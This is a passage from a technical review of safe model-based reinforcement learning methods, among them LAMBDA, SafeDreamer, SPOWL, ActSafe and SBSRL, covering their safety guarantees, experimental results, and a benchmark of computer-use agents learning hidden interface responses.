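A more basic problem is that all the networks can agree and still be wrong. In the filtered log from the five-cell corridor, "right" from cells 1, 2 and 3 always moves the robot one cell further. Five networks that receive the cell number as an input could all learn to add one, and so predict that "right" from cell 4 leads to cell 5. Their disagreement is zero, so the agent treats the move as well understood, although it has no data on it. If the floor drops there, the robot falls. The networks share their data, design and training method, so they may fill a gap in the data in the same way. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges a related weakness. Its safety theorem requires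 at least one sampled model to be close to the truth, and an ensemble of networks is not guaranteed to contain one.

Five models are also very few. Even if the models were random draws from a perfectly calibrated belief, the true dynamics would be like a sixth draw, so a given policy would have a one-in-six chance of incurring a higher cost in reality than under all five models. With 30 models, the chance would be about 3%.

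Planning increases the risk. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. For example, if 1,000 plans all have a true cost of 5, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest predicted cost will be only about 1.8.

### Violations during training and after it

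Researchers usually test these agents in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, or in its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which includes all the original tasks. A robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box without hitting obstacles. A typical limit is an expected cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, an agent can be unsafe in an average of 2.5% of steps and still meet the limit.

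An agent can crash thousands of times while it learns and still end up with a policy that rarely crashes, so a safe final policy doesn't show that training was safe.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, an early agent of this kind that learns from 64 × 64 pixel images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that one network passes through during training, then draws several models from that distribution instead of training a full ensemble. It simulates each policy in all of these models and keeps the highest predicted reward and the highest predicted cost, which may come from different models. This makes the agent optimistic about its task and pessimistic about safety, assuming the true dynamics are among the plausible models.

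LAMBDA enforces the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price on each unit of cost. After each update, the price λ changes to

max(0, λ + μ·(predicted cost − limit))

where μ sets the size of the adjustment. If the limit is 25, the predicted cost is 35 and μ is 0.1, the price rises by 1. The agent can therefore exceed the limit for a while before the price is high enough to change its behaviour. LAMBDA met the limit on all six tasks of a standard Safety Gym set and needed less data than the earlier methods in the comparison, but it doesn't guarantee that its policies are safe while it learns.

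Weidong Huang and colleagues introduced SafeDreamer in 2023, aiming for almost no safety violations. Its planner discards action sequences whose predicted cost exceeds a fixed threshold. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov found that such a threshold is hard to choose when the predictions include long-term costs. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the model predicts high costs and a low threshold rejects most plans, which stalls learning. A high threshold allows learning but leads to many more violations.

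The SPOWL agent compares each plan with its current policy and follows the plan only if the predicted reward is at least as high and the predicted cost is no higher. It simulates three steps and uses learned estimates for everything after that. SPOWL has several networks for predicting costs and averages their long-term estimates, because using the highest estimate degraded the learned policies and using the lowest caused dangerous violations. It has only one network for the dynamics, so the ensemble makes the cost estimates more reliable but doesn't represent a set of plausible worlds.

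Latyshev and colleagues report both kinds of cost after five million steps. TD-MPC2, which has no safety constraint, is the agent on which they based SPOWL's world model:

| Task | Agent | Return | Final policy's cost per episode | Cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| | SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 51.5 |
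| Point robot, harder course | SPOWL | 13.7 | 4.8 | 28.0 |
| | SafeDreamer | 5.2 | 0 | 22.1 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 164.1 |
| Four-legged robot | SPOWL | 19.0 | 0.3 | 28.6 |
| | SafeDreamer | 1.1 | 0 | 26.0 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.9 | 72.6 | 65.9 |

On the easier course, SPOWL's final policy is nearly free of violations, but the agent accumulated a total cost of about 66,000 during training. A final cost of zero can also mean that the agent has learned very little, as with SafeDreamer on the four-legged robot. All the agents here received positions and distance readings, whereas SafeDreamer's strongest published results are on images, so the comparison may not show SafeDreamer at its best.

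SPOWL's world model predicts rewards and costs without reconstructing the robot's observations. When Latyshev and colleagues also trained it to reconstruct them, safety did not improve and the return fell considerably. This result is consistent with value equivalence.

### ActSafe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) requires the agent to stay within its expected-cost limit during learning. The algorithm first ignores the task and uses its own uncertainty as the reward. Among the policies it has certified, it picks the one whose path could pass through the most uncertain states under some plausible model. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising the task reward.

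The first stage follows the usual loop for extending a safe region, except that the safe set contains whole policies. The agent starts with at least one policy that it knows to be safe. It can add a new policy π if the set already contains a policy π′ such that

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit, P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any plausible model, and D is an upper bound on how much the expected cost can change when the agent switches from π′ to π. For two policies whose actions differ by Δ at every step, D is at most

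T · ( L_c·Δ + T·C·L_f·Δ/σ )

where T is the length of the run, C the highest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the dynamics can change. The first term covers the different actions themselves, and the second covers the different states to which they lead.

The policy changes this allows can be tiny. Suppose a run has 20 steps, C, L_c and L_f are all 1, and σ is 0.1. If the cost limit is 2 and the certified policy's cost is at most 1, the new policy's actions can differ from the certified policy's by at most 0.00025. The set can grow again after each round, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

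The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a known bound on the kernel norm of the dynamics, and valid limits on how fast the cost and dynamics change. Under these assumptions, with high probability, every policy ActSafe uses while exploring meets the cost limit. After enough exploration, it can also find a policy within ε of the best one that an agent could certify in H rounds of expansion if it knew every policy's cost to within ε. The number of episodes in the theorem grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is the length of a run, so doubling T multiplies the number by at least 64. The theorem is therefore more useful as a proof that the method eventually works than as a guide to how long it takes.

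The practical version drops D and accepts any policy that stays within the cost limit under every model in the current set. This is still safe if the true dynamics are in that set. For images, As and colleagues use an ensemble of recurrent networks, which compress the past images and actions into a short list of numbers. Like SOOPER, they add λ times the networks' disagreement to the predicted cost of each step instead of searching for the worst model. They tune λ by hand, so the cost estimate is pessimistic only if the penalty covers the model's error. In the corridor, where the networks agree on the untried move, the penalty is zero for any λ.

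ActSafe also replaces LAMBDA's penalty on cost with a *logarithmic barrier*, a penalty that grows without bound as the predicted cost rises toward its limit. When As and colleagues restored LAMBDA's penalty, the agent broke its constraints during learning, even though it had the same initial data. Some of the violations in such experiments therefore come from the optimiser, not the world model.

The first experiments used Gaussian processes on two simulated systems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe incurred no safety cost. A version that relied on the average model was unsafe, and so was OPAX, an exploration method without constraints. All three then used their learned models to swing the pendulum or the pole upright, a task they had not been trained on. ActSafe earned less reward on this test than the other two.

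In the image tests, the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without a direct penalty for unsafe behaviour. It then had to keep its total penalty within 25 per episode. ActSafe incurred much lower penalties than three other methods: LAMBDA, a version of SafeDreamer, and an older model-free method. Its return was slightly below LAMBDA's. In three harder tasks, where the agent received little or no reward until it was close to its target, ActSafe exceeded the limit only once and performed much better than an agent that looked only for reward.

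Safety limits sometimes reduced how much exploration the agent needed. On a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, OPAX had not learned the dynamics well enough after a million steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. ActSafe needed only a million, which As and colleagues attribute to its smaller region of permitted states. OPAX had to learn about many states the task did not require.

In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in a simulator instead of using the initial data, then continued in an environment with different motor gearing and floor damping. Without pessimism and the barrier, it sometimes violated the limit after the change.

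### Checking every sampled model

Penalising disagreement can make a planner too cautious, because models can disagree about things that don't affect safety. Suppose half of the robot's networks predict that "dock" leads to the left charging bay, half predict the right bay, and both bays are safe. A penalised planner may reject the command because the disagreement is large. A planner that calculates the cost under each network gets zero every time and accepts the command.

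*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a recent preprint, follows this second approach with an algorithm called SBSRL. Before it starts, the agent draws a set of possible versions of the dynamics, and it uses a policy only if the expected cost under every version is at least a set margin below the limit. After each episode, it adjusts any sample that falls outside the confidence intervals. For example, if the interval for a prediction is 4 to 6 centimetres, a sample that predicts 8 is changed to predict 6. As long as the intervals contain the true values, this adjustment never moves a sample further from them.

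The safety theorem requires at least one sample to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. With d_x state variables, a bound B on the kernel norm and an allowed failure probability δ, the number of samples that guarantees this is

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −d_x·(B²/2 + φ(ζ)) ) )

Here exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a function drawn from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of zero everywhere. If B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 100,000 samples for two state variables and 2.2 billion for four.

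Choosing a larger ζ reduces this number but increases the margin, which is

ζ · √d_x · T² · C / σ

A margin of 1 requires ζ to be 0.000005 with four state variables, runs of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 samples, so the theorem doesn't explain their safety record.

SBSRL also explores by a different rule, maximising the predicted reward while requiring the total uncertainty along the run to reach a set threshold. If the most rewarding policy already visits enough uncertain states, no additional exploration is needed. The agent stops exploring when no certified policy reaches the threshold. By then, the theorem guarantees accurate predictions of reward and cost for every certified policy. The final policy is close to the best one that is safe by a margin and, as in the work of Prajapat and colleagues, connected to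 the starting policies.

On the pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL met the cost limit in every episode of the main experiments, while a version that checked only the average model violated it on both tasks. SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes only exploring. These experiments used a shortcut that the theory doesn't cover, drawing a fresh prediction at every step. In a separate comparison, returns were similar when the samples stayed the same throughout a run, although one way of drawing them led to small violations on the cart task.

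The neural-network version of SBSRL uses an ensemble of five networks. It keeps each network's rollouts separate and learns a cost estimate for each one. In simulation, it started with data from an earlier policy that could be unsafe. Over 25 runs on each of five tasks, SBSRL stayed within its limits in every episode and earned more reward than the safe alternatives. On the cart task, larger ensembles left a wider safety margin but slightly reduced performance.

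The hardware test followed Wendl and colleagues' set-up for SOOPER, in which a remote-controlled car had to drive past tyres to a goal. The car started with 25,000 transitions collected by a safe but mediocre policy, then learned for 75 episodes, and the researchers repeated this three times. SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within its cost limit, which again allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used the average cost estimate had higher costs.

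### Measuring the model as well as the policy

LAMBDA, ActSafe, SPOWL and SBSRL report returns and costs, not how accurately the world model predicts the effects of actions outside its training data. These results provide little evidence about identifiability because they can't reveal model errors in states the policy never visits. Even in states it does visit, a high return may be partly due to the policy correcting for the model's errors.

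ActSafe's pendulum test comes closest to testing the model, because the agent had to plan for a task using data it had not collected for that task. But a successful plan tests the model only on the states and actions in that plan.

The initial data also limit what the experiments can show. An agent that explores for 200,000 steps without a safety penalty may already have experienced the outcomes it must later avoid, as if the corridor robot had fallen a few times before the filter was switched on. The experiments therefore show that the agent can learn to behave safely from data that may include unsafe outcomes, but not that safe data alone would have been enough. SBSRL's race car is a better test of this because its initial policy was safe, but the reported results don't include the model's error on more dangerous manoeuvres.

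Researchers could measure this in a simulator by returning it, after training, to states that the agent had visited, applying actions that the agent's policy would avoid, and comparing the outcomes with the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues did this for systems with two state variables. Reporting the error and the ensemble's disagreement separately for familiar, rare and forbidden actions would also show whether the networks disagree more where their predictions are less accurate.

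### Software agents that have to probe an interface

An agent that operates a computer through its screen also has to learn how its surroundings respond. The preprint *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with short tasks in which the effect of a mouse movement changes from one episode to the next. It includes no safety constraints. In one task, the agent drags an object into a matching outline. The object follows the cursor exactly in the ordinary version, but in the harder version it moves g times the commanded distance, and the first image doesn't reveal g. If a command of 100 pixels moves the object by 50, then g = 0.5, and the agent needs a command of 600 to cover the remaining 300 pixels. The unknown g plays the same role as the strength of the robot's steering.

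In a second task, the agent has to find one of ten identical items by moving over them to reveal their labels. The harder version again hides how far each movement shifts the view. These are the success rates over 150 episodes of each version:

| Agent | Drag, ordinary | Drag, hidden response | Ten items, ordinary | Ten items, hidden response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 56.0% |
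| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.3% |
| LatentLearner-9B, from demonstrations | 96.0% | 41.3% | 99.3% | 40.7% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 96.7% | 92.0% | 100% | 75.3% |

LatentLearner-9B is a small model that Lu and colleagues trained on demonstrations of probing and correction in these tasks, so its scores don't show that it would adapt to an unfamiliar kind of interface. The last row combines two versions of it, each trained further on one pair of tasks.

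Success alone doesn't prove that an agent has identified g. An agent that always commands a movement equal to the remaining distance can succeed without estimating g. With g = 0.5, each movement halves the error, so an initial error of 300 pixels falls below 5 after six movements. The size of this agent's commands relative to the error is the same for every g, whereas an agent that has identified g would scale its commands by 1/g. The correlation between the trained model's relative command size and 1/g was 0.61 after the demonstrations and 0.80 after reinforcement learning. This is evidence that the model adapts to the hidden response, although a simple rule such as "push harder if the object fell short" could also produce a correlation.

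An interface's design affects what an agent can learn before it commits to an action. If a drag is a single action, the agent sees the result only after releasing the object. Lu and colleagues separate the movement from pressing and releasing the button, and show the agent a new image after each step. When they trained the model with single-action clicks and drags instead, its average success rate across the benchmark's six tasks fell from 50.0% to 19.6%.

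In a third task, the agent must rotate part of an image until it lines up with the rest, and a wrong first release counts as a failure. Before releasing the part, the agent can experiment with movements without penalty, up to a limit on the number of turns. Some agents still released it before they had seen the effect of their movement. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reached the correct position and then moved past it before releasing it.

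Lu and colleagues also gave Astra two extra sentences, one telling it to explore before attempting the task and one describing the type of control. With hidden responses, its successes in 50 episodes of each task rose from 28 to 41 for the ten items and from 1 to 11 for dragging. Astra could have made the same informative movements without these instructions.
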